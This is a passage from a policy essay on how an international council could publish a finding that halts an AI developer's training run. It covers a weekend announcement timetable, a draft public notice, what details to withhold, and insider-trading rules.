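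Past trading halts haven't always calmed investors. In 1994, Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin reported more trading and larger price swings after New York Stock Exchange halts than after periods of similar price movement without a halt. The news behind a halt may have been unusually important, so this doesn't prove that the halts caused the swings. China's experience in January 2016 is more worrying. Its new rules paused trading when the main index fell 5% and closed the market at 7%. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the limits were reached. The market closed early twice in four days, and regulators dropped the system.

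A news halt is less likely to cause a rush, because its timing doesn't depend on the price. It would be a useful backup for weekday emergencies, but a weekend announcement gives investors much more time.

### A timetable for D

In this example, D's case doesn't require an emergency order because evaluators are supervising the run and the council has had weeks to consider its decision. The council meets in Vienna late on a Friday and votes for a six-month halt. It meets on the same Friday each month, whether or not it has a finding to decide, so that holding a meeting doesn't reveal that there is one.

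The timetable assumes winter hours.

| UTC | New York | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 21:00 | Friday 4 pm | New York's main session closes. Delegates enter a locked room without phones. |
| 23:30 | 6:30 pm | The council votes. |
| 23:35 | 6:35 pm | The director sends the stop order to named duty officers at D and P, and to one official in each country that must enforce it. |
| Saturday 00:30 | 7:30 pm | Evaluators confirm that the run has stopped and D has locked the weights. D's chief executive and lawyers receive the final text. |
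| 01:00 | 8 pm | After-hours trading ends in New York. |
| 01:05 | 8:05 pm | The body publishes the finding. D publishes its own announcement. Rivals, other governments, exchanges and regulators learn of it from the public text. |
| 01:10 | 8:10 pm | Delegates leave the room. |
| 15:00 | Saturday 10 am | The body answers questions in a public broadcast and posts the answers. |
| Sunday 18:00 | Sunday 1 pm | Deadline for the body to correct errors. C and P aim to announce any changes to their sales forecasts by now. |
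| 23:00 | 6 pm | Index futures and Nextrade open. |
| Monday 00:00 | 7 pm | Tokyo and Seoul open. |
| 08:00 | Monday 3 am | Amsterdam opens. |
| 14:30 | 9:30 am | New York's main session opens. |

Only 95 minutes pass between the vote and publication. American shares can trade after hours for most of that time, so the stop order should go to as few people as possible. If a leak appears at midnight, the director publishes immediately and asks Nasdaq to suspend trading in D, C and P until the after-hours session ends. The delegates have to stay until after 2 am in Vienna, which is unpleasant but less harmful than a leak.

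The public broadcast replaces private briefings, because an official who explains the terms to one bank on Saturday could give that bank's clients an advantage on Monday. D's finance chief also needs to keep to published information when talking to investors, or D could breach Regulation FD.

The notice itself should start with the facts that affect earnings:

> The council has found that D's current training run met the halt trigger. D's model completed 83 of 100 AI research tasks without human help; the agreed limit is 80. D has stopped the run and may not resume it, or start another at the same scale, for six months. D may continue to sell its existing models. No other developer has to pause. The council will review the halt in five months.

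Below this, the body can publish the vote, its reasons, D's reply and any objections from staff. It should state what D must show before it can resume, because investors might otherwise treat six months as the start of an indefinite halt. The body should also give the margin of error around the 83% score and explain how it decided the evidence was strong enough.

The body should withhold anything that would help someone misuse or steal the model, including the exact tasks, the prompts that drew out its dangerous abilities, any security flaws at D, and where D keeps the weights. It can also remove trade secrets such as D's training methods, but not the length of the halt or its effect on other companies. A short list of the kinds of material it has removed would let readers judge how much they are missing.

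Some facts matter to both investors and attackers. If D's model had found a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography, Bitcoin owners would want to know, but naming the flaw could help thieves before defenders were ready. Anthropic and OpenAI kept the names, methods and exact discovery dates secret and offered only general reassurance. A finding body would probably have to do the same until defenders could protect the affected systems, and accept that the prices of sound assets might fall along with those of vulnerable ones.

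The insider list has to stay open after publication because withheld facts can remain inside information. The ban on trading should cover cryptocurrency too. Bitcoin generally falls outside MAR, but the EU's separate cryptocurrency law also forbids insider dealing. An evaluator who knew the name of the broken algorithm shouldn't trade Bitcoin until that name was public.
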